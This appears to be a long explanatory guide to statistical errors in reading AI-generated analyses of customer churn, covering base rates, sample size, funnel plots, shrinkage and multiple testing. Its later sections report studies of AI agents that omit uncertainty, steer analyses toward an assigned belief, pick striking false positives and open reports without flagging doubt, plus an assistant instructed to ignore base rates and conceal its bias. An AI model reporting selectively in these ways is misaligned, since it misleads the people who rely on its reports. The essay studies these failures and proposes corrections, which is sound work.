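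People make the same mistake in problems that don't involve resemblance, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) describes a problem in which a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the cab was green, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the cab was green is 41%, but the median answer was 80%, and only about a tenth of people answered close to 41%.

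Another of Bar-Hillel's problems is closer to what an analysis tool might report. Among young adults, the suicide rate is three times as high for single people as for married people, and 80% of the age group is married. Bar-Hillel asked 37 people what share of those who die by suicide are single. The correct answer is 43%, but their median answer was 75%, which would be right only if the two groups were the same size. If a tool reports that customers on monthly plans cancel three times as often as those on annual plans, a reader could make the same mistake and conclude that most cancellations come from monthly plans.

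Bar-Hillel (1980), the published paper of the same name, argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case and let the most relevant item dominate. The witness saw this cab, whereas the 85% is about cabs in general. If so, people should use a base rate that seems to be about the case itself. Bar-Hillel had tested this in the earlier report by keeping the numbers and changing the story. One of two motors in a pumping station has caused 85% of past breakdowns, which makes the base rate sound like a fact about a bad motor. A device that is right 80% of the time indicates that the other motor caused the current breakdown. The median estimate of the chance that the device was right, from 39 people, was 40%, which is almost exactly correct.

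Weakening the specific evidence had a similar effect. In another version of the cab problem, the victim heard an intercom, which 80% of green cabs and 20% of blue cabs have. The median answer from 35 people was 48%. Individual answers varied widely in both versions, so the medians overstate how well people did the calculation. They still suggest that a tool should present the 2% as a fact about the customers on the list, for example by putting "about one in seven of these customers will leave" above their names.

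### Counts instead of percentages

The form of the numbers also matters. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this type, each in two versions. One problem was about breast cancer screening. In percentages, 1% of women have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. In counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is 8 / (8 + 95), or about 8%.

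Students reasoned correctly in 16% of their answers when given percentages and 46% when given counts. When the researchers had already combined some of the figures (103 women test positive, 8 women have cancer and test positive), the success rates were 28% with percentages and 50% with counts. An answer counted only if it was exactly right after rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method. The format seems to matter for experts too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians reached the correct answer 46% of the time with counts, and that counts helped on all four diagnostic tasks in the study.

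Counts help because they leave less to calculate. They already include the base rate, since 8 and 95 come from the same 1,000 women, so a reader can forget that 10 in 1,000 have cancer and still get the right answer. This works only if all the counts come from one population. "80 out of 100 leavers and 10 out of 100 stayers" doesn't include the base rate, because the two hundreds are separate samples. Writing percentages as shares of a group ("1% of women") didn't help either. In a second experiment with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found 60 correct solutions with that wording and 66 with single-case probabilities.

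The students' working also shows that many errors were not base-rate neglect. The most common mistake was to multiply the base rate by the detection rate and stop. For the firm, that gives 160 out of 10,000, or 1.6%, which uses the base rate but doesn't account for the customer already having been flagged. A manager who made this mistake would dismiss a useful warning. Only some students confused the two conditional probabilities, which would give 80%.

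Even with counts, only about half of the answers in this experiment were correct, and later studies have often found lower success rates. But the manager, unlike the students, can have the tool do the calculation. Asking it how many of the flagged customers left removes the need for Bayes' rule.

### When ignoring the base rate is reasonable

In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argued that psychologists had oversold the fallacy. He read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is stated in counts, or when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the case. The classic results partly support him. The gap between 50% and 55% in the engineer problem was small but too large to attribute to chance, and people did much better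 with the motors.

Koehler also questioned the standard for judging answers correct. A textbook problem supplies one base rate and guarantees that it applies, whereas real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date. The engineer problem depends on the descriptions being drawn at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, treated this condition as crucial to whether people see the problem as one about base rates. Someone who doubts that the draw was random has a reason to give the 30% less weight.

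The firm has this problem too, because its 2,000 recent joiners cancel more often than its other customers. If the model flags leavers and stayers at the same rates in both groups, the results are:

| Customers | Base rate | Flagged | Of whom leave | Chance of leaving if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in the past six months | 4% | 256 | 64 | 25% |
| Joined earlier | 1.5% | 884 | 96 | 11% |
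| All | 2% | 1,140 | 160 | 14% |

All three percentages in the last column are correct. For a recent joiner, 25% is the better answer, and a manager who insisted on the firm-wide 2% would underestimate the risk. But narrower groups have fewer people, so their base rates are less certain. The price rise might also have made last year's rate a poor guide to next month's. Even so, 80% is not a sensible answer, because this model would need a base rate of about 33% to produce it, which is not plausible for the firm.

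*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), one of the replies published with Koehler's article, accepted much of the critique but defended laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard. That defense seems right for the manager's purposes, because the firm can count how many flagged customers left and compare the manager's estimate with the correct answer. The cases Koehler had in mind don't always have a correct answer.

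### Learning the wrong base rate from a tool

The classic studies gave people a base rate and a piece of evidence, but someone who uses an AI tool every day may also pick up a sense of what is common from the tool's output. Von Felten and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They recruited 46 adults in the United Kingdom, most with little medical knowledge, and asked them to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions gave the base rates in words: colds were the most prevalent human disease, influenza was common, and dengue was very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe. All three diseases can cause the patients' ten symptoms, so the base rates should have mattered a great deal.

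Each person used two versions of the tool in random order, for 60 patients each. The balanced model was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. About 90% of the unbalanced model's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. Participants did not know this. They answered before and after seeing each piece of advice.

After advice from the balanced model, people chose dengue and influenza less often and colds more often, which was a move towards the true base rates. After advice from the unbalanced model, they chose dengue more often. Multiplying out the odds ratios in the study's regression, and leaving aside the trend over time, gives approximately these shares:

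| Model | When | Cold | Influenza | Dengue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Before advice | 39% | 37% | 25% |
| Balanced | After advice | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Unbalanced | Before advice | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Unbalanced | After advice | 31% | 35% | 34% |

People's choices moved towards dengue even though they did not always follow the unbalanced model's advice. When their first answer was wrong and its advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model.

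More worryingly, as people worked through the patients, they became less likely to choose dengue over a cold with the balanced model and more likely to with the unbalanced one. This happened even in the answers they gave before seeing any advice on a patient. They seem to have absorbed the rate of dengue implied by the tool's advice. A manager who reads a list of 1,140 "likely leavers" every month might likewise come to believe that cancellations are much more common than they are, and let that belief affect decisions made without the tool.

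This evidence is only suggestive. The sample was small, and the tests of base-rate neglect were exploratory because the researchers changed their method of analysis after registering the study and later added the trend over time. The regression also seems to have treated about 11,000 choices as independent, although each person made 240 of them, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also selected cases so that each model gave wrong advice exactly half the time. On the full set of test cases, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%, and people may respond differently to a tool that is usually right.

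It is also unclear how much base-rate neglect there was for the tool to amplify. Von Felten and colleagues concluded that people showed little neglect of dengue's rarity at the start, since they chose it less often than a cold. They did find a problem with colds and influenza, which people chose about equally often. But comparing dengue with a cold is a lenient test. People chose dengue for a quarter of patients, which is far too often if the patients are ordinary Europeans, because Europe had only six locally acquired cases. By that standard, people neglected the base rate from the beginning, and the unbalanced model made the neglect worse. The researchers also accept that anchoring on the tool's answer could explain some of the pattern.

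Von Felten and colleagues recommend balanced training data, but "balanced" is misleading here. Equal numbers of colds and dengue cases still make dengue look much more common than it is in Europe. The model trained on those equal numbers still gave distorted advice, though less distorted than the other model's. A file with equal numbers of the firm's leavers and stayers would be balanced in the same sense, and it would produce the 89% error described earlier unless someone corrected for the true rate.

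### An assistant built to ignore base rates

A larger experiment appears to show that a tool's neglect of base rates does little harm. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. After exclusions, 991 participants remained, each with one of three assistants.

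Two of the assistants ran on GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time. The researchers told one to reason like a very accurate human forecaster, starting from the base rates of similar past events and then adjusting. They told the other never to consider base rates or track records, to take extreme positions and to hide its bias. The third assistant, for the control group, was a much weaker model told not to forecast.

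Both of the stronger assistants reduced average error compared with the control group, the careful one by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. The similar results are surprising because the biased assistant's forecasts were worse on all six questions when the researchers asked it directly. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, while the careful assistant overestimated it by 20%.

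One question, which asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large influence on this result. Many people underestimated this enormous number by several orders of magnitude, some perhaps because they confused it with the price of a bitcoin, so the biased assistant's tendency to give extreme numbers was an advantage. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced average error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm this version of the result.

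On the five remaining questions, the error of the median forecast was 0.11 with the careful assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the biased assistant (in units based on the spread of errors in the control group). The biased assistant therefore made the median forecast worse, even though it lowered the average error. It probably stopped some people from making wild guesses by giving them a number of roughly the right size, but pulled others away from a reasonable estimate. A firm that looked only at average error would miss the second effect.

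The experiment can't show whether the biased assistant amplified base-rate neglect. Schoenegger and colleagues measured the size of people's errors, not how much weight they gave to base rates, and nobody made forecasts without an AI assistant. The biased assistant's instructions also combined base-rate neglect with overconfidence, one-sided evidence and concealment, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The result does imply that a tool can improve people's answers overall and still have a serious bias. A manager who finds that forecasts have improved since the firm adopted the tool would still need to check how many of the flagged customers leave.

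The manager could easily copy the careful assistant's instructions by asking the tool to start with the share of similar customers who left in past months, and then explain how far the evidence about a particular customer should move the estimate. The experiment offers only modest support for this approach, since the careful assistant's advantage over the biased one depends on excluding the Bitcoin question, and the careful assistant's prompt included much advice besides starting from the base rate.

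## Checking how much data stands behind a pattern

Narrower groups give more relevant base rates, but they contain fewer people. Suppose the firm's 10,000 customers belong to 52 local branches. Two city branches have 4,000 customers each, and the other 50 have 40 each. The manager asks the tool, "Which are our worst branches?"

Suppose also that every customer, whatever their branch, has the same 2% chance of cancelling this month. A tool that sorts the branches by cancellation rate will still produce a list of the worst, and the branches at the top will all be small.

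### Why small groups have extreme rates

The standard error of a proportion measures how far an observed rate typically strays from the true rate by chance:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a branch's rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of customers. If the true rate is 2%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for a branch with 40 customers and 0.22 points for one with 4,000. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many customers make the error only ten times smaller. The formula assumes that customers decide independently. If a rival opens next door and ten people leave together, the rates will vary more than the formula implies.

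About 95% of the time, an observed rate falls within two standard errors of the true one, so a city branch will usually show a rate between 1.6% and 2.4%. A small branch can't show a rate in that range at all, because a single cancellation out of 40 is already 2.5%. The binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count, predicts this for the 50 small branches:

| Cancellations in the month | Observed rate | Expected number of small branches |
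|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22.3 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 18.2 |
| 2 | 5% | 7.2 |
| 3 or more | 7.5% or more | 2.3 |

About two branches will therefore seem to lose customers at nearly four times the firm's average rate, and the tool will list them as the worst. A list of the best branches would be just as misleading, since it would contain the 22 or so small branches that happened to lose nobody. The city branches would be in the middle of the ranking.

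Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, describes the same pattern in American data. The counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, and so are the counties with the highest rates. In a county of 100 people, no cancer deaths puts the county in the lowest group and one death puts it among the highest. Someone who looked only at the lowest rates might conclude that clean country living protects people.

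This mistake can be expensive. In the 1990s, several foundations paid to split large American schools into smaller ones, partly because small schools were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and a colleague checked fifth-grade reading scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference, but so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools. On average, size made no apparent difference in the fifth grade, and in the eleventh grade larger schools did better.

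Acting on the list can make it look right. The two "worst" branches will average 0.8 cancellations each next month (40 × 2%), whatever the firm does. If the manager replaces the staff, the new staff will appear to have cut cancellations by almost three quarters. An extreme result is usually followed by a more ordinary one, a pattern called regression toward the mean. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes flight instructors who overlooked this pattern. Trainees usually landed worse after being praised for an excellent landing and better after being told off for a terrible one, so the instructors concluded that praise was harmful.

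The manager wants to know whether something is wrong with the branch, and 40 decisions in one month are little evidence about that, even though the table includes every customer in the branch. Sampling error would not matter if the question were only how many people cancelled last month. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), which covers how people read the output of machine learning, mentions a related error. People may trust a sample because it covers a large share of its population, although the absolute number of cases matters far more when the population is large.

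### How people judge small samples

Tversky and Kahneman asked students which of two hospitals would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. About 45 babies were born each day in the larger hospital and about 15 in the smaller.

The smaller hospital records more such days. With 15 births, more than 60% boys means at least ten, which happens on about 15% of days, or 55 days a year. With 45 births, it means at least 28, which happens on about 7% of days, or 25 a year. Of the 95 students, 53 said the two hospitals would record about the same number, 21 chose the larger hospital, and only 21 (22%) correctly chose the smaller one.

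Another of their problems shows that people can misjudge which of two pieces of evidence is stronger. An urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of them one colour and a third the other. One person draws five balls, of which four are red, and another draws 20, of which 12 are red. Most people think the first draw is stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80% is more than 60%. But each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them. The first draw has three more reds than whites, which gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1. The second has four more, which gives 16 to 1.

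Training doesn't reliably stop people from ignoring sample size. Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced research psychologists also put too much faith in small samples. The statistician Gelman (2005), who teaches with the cancer example, wrote that most students get it wrong every year. In research from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, reported on the website Open Forum, statistics students and senior executives ignored sample size as much as the public did.

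People can also trust large samples too little. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) tested asking people to state what they expected before they saw a chart. This helped, but participants who did so still drew the correct conclusion from large samples only 66% of the time. A manager with the same habit might take a 7.5% rate in a small branch too seriously and dismiss a rise from 2% to 3% in a city branch, even though the rise would be far stronger evidence of a problem.

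### What AI reports leave out

No published experiment seems to test directly whether readers notice the sample size in an AI-written summary. Better evidence exists on whether agents report uncertainty without being specifically asked to. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of a language model and agent software on 100 scientific research tasks. An AI judge read the code, logs and final report from each of the 800 runs. In 52% of the runs, the agent drew conclusions without significance tests, confidence intervals or any other measure of uncertainty. The share ranged from 44% for GLM-5.2 to 71% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and was 52% for Claude Opus 4.8, so strong models have this problem too.

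This failing is broader than leaving out the sample size, because a report that gave the number of cases but no interval could still count as a failure. The judge agreed well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues did not publish its agreement on this failing. The agents were doing open-ended science, and reports may be better or worse when the request is to rank branches.

Asking a model for accuracy in general terms may not help much. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that language models often left out details that limited a study's conclusions. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B stated broader conclusions than the original text in 26% to 73% of cases. Those models are now old, and the study measured how broad the claims were, not how often the summaries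 omitted the number of participants. It also didn't measure whether readers trusted the inflated claims, as *LLM or Human?* (2026) points out.

We therefore have to infer the effect on readers from the older experiments. Students ignored the number of births even though the question stated it, so a manager is unlikely to ask about a number the report never mentions. It is less clear whether an AI tool makes this neglect worse. An ordinary spreadsheet sorted by cancellation rate would mislead the manager in the same way, and a tool that showed "3 of 40 customers" without being asked might reduce the neglect.

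### Counts, intervals and minimum sizes

The easiest remedy is to ask for the count behind every percentage and a 95% confidence interval. The interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least about 95% of the time. It runs from 1.6% to 20% for 3 cancellations among 40 customers, and from 1.6% to 2.5% for 80 among 4,000. The manager can see from this that the small branch might be terrible or ordinary.

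The tool needs to use the right method to estimate uncertainty. A common shortcut puts the observed rate into the standard error formula in place of the true rate. For a branch with no cancellations, this gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that no customer there will ever leave. An exact binomial interval for the same branch runs from 0% to about 9%.

Intervals work well for a question about one branch, or a few that the manager chose in advance. They are less reliable for picking the worst of 50, because making many comparisons produces false positives. The chance that at least one small branch will have four or more cancellations is about one in three, and the interval for four (2.8% to 24%) excludes the true rate of 2%. People may also overlook the interval. In the experiment with charts, showing the uncertainty of the sample had no reliable effect on whether people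 drew the right conclusion.

A minimum group size keeps small groups out of a ranking even if the reader wouldn't notice they were small. If the manager wants to know a 2% rate to within about one percentage point either way, the standard error must be half a point, which requires 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² = 784 customers. The manager could tell the tool not to rank any group smaller than 800. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* makes a similar suggestion for software that finds rules in data, where the user can set the smallest number of cases a rule must cover. It also warns against giving that number as a percentage. For example, "This pattern covers 0.4% of customers" doesn't show that the pattern covers only 40 people.

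A minimum size suits routine dashboards, where nobody will study each figure. But here it would remove all 50 small branches, which serve a fifth of the firm's customers. The tool could combine them into one group of 2,000, with a standard error of 0.3 points, and compare that group with the city branches. That would show whether small branches in general have a problem, but not which branches do.

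### Funnel plots

When the manager needs to check every branch, a funnel plot is more useful. This chart shows the number of customers along the bottom and the cancellation rate up the side. Each branch is a dot, and a horizontal line marks the overall rate. Curved lines above and below it show how far the rate for a branch of each size would usually vary from the overall rate by chance alone. The curves are far apart for small branches and close together for large ones, like a funnel on its side.

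*Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004* used this method to compare how English hospitals treated heart attacks. It set the limits at three standard errors from the average, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution. The exact calculation changes which of the firm's small branches stand out. The rough limit is 2% + 3 × 2.2% = 8.6%, so a branch with four cancellations (10%) would stand out, but with the exact limit, only a branch with five or more (12.5%) does. For the city branches, the upper limit is about 2.7%.

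The funnel plot gives few false alarms, but it can miss real problems. If one small branch had a true cancellation rate of 6%, three times the average, it would have only a 9% chance of reaching five cancellations in a month. With a year of data and the same rates, its chance of falling outside the limits would be more than 90%. So the manager shouldn't conclude that a branch inside the limits is fine. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* similarly concludes that real differences may exist among Dutch intensive care units inside the limits.

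Very large groups have the opposite problem, because trivial differences can fall outside their narrow limits. A city branch with many students might lose slightly more customers for reasons its staff can't control. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes an adjustment by the statistician David Spiegelhalter that stops the funnel from narrowing indefinitely.

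*A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots* (Anell, Hagberg and colleagues, 2017) tested how the choice of display affects decisions. In the experiment, 221 Swedish health care decision-makers saw results for 12 to 16 hospitals on each of four measures of cancer care, either in ranked tables or in funnel plots. For each hospital, they could do nothing, ask for more information or intervene. People with ranked tables suggested action 44% of the time, compared with 21% for people with funnel plots. The funnel plot group's actions were more appropriate on average, but the group more often failed to act when it should have. The better display therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The firm can tolerate many false alarms if a check means a phone call to the branch, but the funnel plot seems safer if it means replacing the staff.

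### Shrinking small groups towards the average

Sometimes the manager needs a best estimate for each branch, for example to divide a retention budget among them. Shrinkage moves each observed rate towards the overall rate, and moves it furthest where there is least data:

estimate = overall rate + w × (observed rate − overall rate)

w = T² / (T² + S²)

S is the branch's standard error, and T is the standard deviation of the branches' true rates, which measures how much the branches really differ. Until now, every branch has had the same true rate, so T was zero and the best estimate for each was 2%. Suppose instead that T is one percentage point. For a small branch, w = 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.022²), or about 0.17, so the estimate moves only about 17% of the way from the overall rate to the branch's observed rate.

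| Branch | Observed rate | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 cancelled | 0% | 0.17 | 1.7% |
| 3 of 40 cancelled | 7.5% | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| 4 of 40 cancelled | 10% | 0.17 | 3.4% |
| 104 of 4,000 cancelled | 2.6% | 0.95 | 2.6% |

The branch with three cancellations is probably somewhat worse than average, but 2.9% is a much better guess than 7.5%. The reasoning is the same as for the flagged customers. Here the overall rate is the base rate, and the branch's own record is the evidence.

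Shrinkage also avoids the mistake of ranking branches by p-value, which a more statistically sophisticated tool might do. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the branch were average. It is about 0.5% for the city branch in the table and 0.8% for the small branch with four cancellations, so the city branch would rank as worse, even though its rate is only slightly above average and the small branch has the higher estimate. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) notes that shrinkage methods are less prone to this error.

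Someone has to estimate T. The usual method, empirical Bayes, compares how much the observed rates vary with how much they would vary by chance. Chance alone would give the 50 small branches a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the observed standard deviation were 2.4, T would be about one point, since 2.4² is roughly 2.2² + 1². But with only 50 branches and one month of data, chance alone could easily produce 2.4 too. The manager should ask the tool which value of T it used and whether a different value would change the decision.

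*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) recommends these methods for repeated decisions about many units, such as identifying low-performing teachers from noisy test results. The retention budget fits that description well. Shrinkage is less suitable for judging a single branch, because a small branch that is terrible will look nearly average until it has more data. The choice of average also matters. If a new branch has only recent joiners, who cancel at 4% a month across the firm, the tool should shrink its rate towards 4%.

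## Limiting the search for a striking result

A pattern based on plenty of data can still mislead the manager if the tool picked it out of many because it was striking. Suppose the manager types, "Find something interesting about who cancels." The tool compares customers by payment method, device, age and so on, and reports that people who pay by card cancel more often. Half of the 10,000 customers pay by card, and 115 of them cancelled last month, compared with 85 of the other half.

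If payment method had nothing to do with cancelling, the chance of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be about 0.03. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so a sound test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real effect.

### One false positive in twenty tests

If the manager had asked only about payment method, a p-value of 0.03 would be fairly good evidence. But suppose the tool tested 20 unrelated traits, none of which affects cancellations. At the 0.05 threshold, the chance that all 20 tests correctly find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The chance that at least one p-value is 0.03 or lower, and so at least as strong as the result for card payers, is 46% if the tool reports the best of the 20 results.

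The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result must have a p-value of 0.0025 or less to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or below. The p-value for the card payers is well above that threshold. But the correction works only if the manager knows how many tests to count, which is often hard to determine.

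### How one test can hide a search

Counting tests is already difficult for the 24 defensible analyses of the price rise, because they use overlapping data and their results tend to agree. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore lower than the 71% expected from 24 independent tests, but still well above 5%.

The problem can arise even if the tool doesn't run all 24. Suppose it draws a few charts, finds a gap between card payers and everyone else, and tests only that gap. If the charts had shown a gap between phone and laptop users instead, it would have tested that one. A p-value assumes that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. When the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named the problem of forking paths, a large part of their point was that it can arise with a single analysis, if different data would have prompted a different one.

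A weak preference for good-looking results is enough to do damage, as an example from Gunsilius and colleagues shows. Imagine an analyst who has two possible tests and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is its p-value. If p is 0.02, the analyst reports that test 98% of the time, and if p is 0.60, 40% of the time. When there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the analyst reports the first test half the time overall. Among the occasions when the analyst does report it, the share with a p-value of u or less is

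(u − u²/2) / (1/2) = 2u − u²

For u = 0.05 this is 9.75%, almost twice the stated 5%. The arithmetic of the test is correct, and the analyst has hidden only the reason for choosing that test.

Human analysts make different analytical choices even when nobody is looking for a striking result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

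### Agents that start with a belief

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* tested whether a belief alone could change how an agent analyses data. The researchers picked four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. They gave each agent a dataset, a short paragraph stating a belief about the question, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. They did not ask for a particular result.

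The agents were copies of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its finding. Twenty agents on each side of four questions produced 160 findings. On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reached systematically different conclusions from the same data.

For immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams who had analysed the same surveys. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which should have destroyed any real relationship, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

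Most of these analyses looked fine to reviewers. A different AI model found no major error in 137 of the 160 (86%). People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also checked 40 of them, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had done the work. In 31 cases (78%), at least two of the three found no major error. The reviewers often disagreed, so this is an imprecise measure of quality. They also read a summary of each analysis without seeing the agent's other 99, so they could judge whether the analysis was defensible but not why the agent had chosen it.

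In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got almost identical estimates in the first round. Their estimates then diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, a process the researchers call exploration. For example, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent both found slightly negative relationships between immigration and support for welfare in simple models. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and decided to adjust for them.

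That adjustment is legitimate, but making it only when the first answer is unwelcome biases the analysis. An agent primed to blame the firm's price rise might likewise adjust for the season if cancellations looked flat, but accept the first result if they had gone up.

Agents widened the gap further when they selected which model to report. On every question, the reported model leaned further towards the agent's assigned belief than the average of the models in the agent's last round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap, and a reader who sees only the final report cannot detect either.

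### The m-value

The same logs allowed the researchers to ask how unusual a reported result is among the results that other defensible analyses would have given. They pooled the models fitted by agents from both sides and by agents with no stated belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed the AI review. The m-value (short for "multiverse value") is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

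An m-value is like a p-value, except that it compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, rather than from the same analysis of new data. Suppose agents log 400 defensible analyses of the firm's price rise, and the manager receives a report attributing 120 of the 200 cancellations to the rise. If only 6 of the 400 analyses give a figure of 120 or more, the m-value is 2 × 6/400 = 0.03. The manager would then know that the reported figure is among the highest the analyses produced.

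The researchers applied this to 897 analyses by the human immigration teams, and 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' pool, 5% would have. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. The researchers take this as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible, but the teams may also have worked differently from the agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried.

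A result with a low m-value can still be correct. The firm's marketing team sent its new email mainly to recent joiners, so the correct analysis separated recent joiners from older customers. If most agents had overlooked that split, the correct analysis would have had a low m-value.

The m-value also depends on which agents produce the comparison analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme beliefs would make an extreme result look ordinary, even though the data and the reported analysis stayed the same. The m-value is most useful when the manager knows which prompts the agents were given.

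### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Asking an AI for something interesting may be riskier than telling it a belief. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from a randomised trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. The researchers asked AI agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and told them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was.

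An analyst who chose one test in advance would get a significant result about 5% of the time, but the agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. The last two columns below cover only the reports that led with a significant result.

| Model | Led with a significant result | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Opening gave a corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 7% |
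| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 10% |

The false positives came from the agents' search through many tests, not from errors in their code. When the researchers took tests that GPT-6-Luna had chosen in similar trials and ran them on new data with no effects, only 4% to 6% came out significant. But nine outcomes at two dates make 18 basic tests, which would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time if they were independent. The agents ran many more by looking at subgroups and alternative models. In reports that led with a significant result, the agents' own count of the tests they had run was typically 90 for GPT-6-Luna and over 300 for the other three.

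I think the prompt was partly responsible for the false positives, since an agent that has to lead with one finding will naturally lead with the strongest. But people do make requests like this, and the agents could have led with the news that nothing held up, as some did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 opened about two-thirds of its significant reports by stating that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction or was consistent with chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in half of its significant reports, and GPT-6-Luna almost never did.

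Most of the reports also corrected the p-value somewhere in the text, so reading to the end may keep a manager from being misled by three of these four models. A manager who reads only the opening will often still be misled.

### The replay correction

Agents differ from human analysts in one helpful way. An agent can start again with no memory of what it did before, so anyone can test whether it would have chosen the same analysis if the data had looked less exciting. Gunsilius and colleagues turned this into a correction for the p-value. For the firm's card payers, it would work like this:

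1. The agent analyses all 10,000 customers, reports p = 0.03 for payment method, and saves the code for that test.
2. A program draws many random samples of, say, 1,000 customers and runs the saved code on each. It puts samples with a p-value of 0.03 or less in a "favourable" pile and the rest in an "unfavourable" pile.
3. On samples from each pile, a fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and chooses its own analysis.
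4. The program counts how often the fresh copies choose the same analysis as the original agent, separately for each pile.

Call the share that choose the same analysis a in the favourable pile and b in the unfavourable pile. Then

selection multiplier = a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

corrected p-value = p × selection multiplier

If payment method makes no difference, a share p of all datasets would be favourable, so the denominator is the agent's overall chance of choosing this analysis. The multiplier therefore measures how much more likely the agent is to report the analysis when it looks good than it is overall.

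Suppose 76 of 250 fresh agents (30.4%) choose payment method on favourable samples and 30 of 250 (12%) do so on unfavourable ones. The multiplier is 0.304 / (0.03 × 0.304 + 0.97 × 0.12) = 2.42, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42, or about 0.07, so the finding is no longer significant. If the agents had chosen payment method equally often on both kinds of sample, the multiplier would have been 1 and the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

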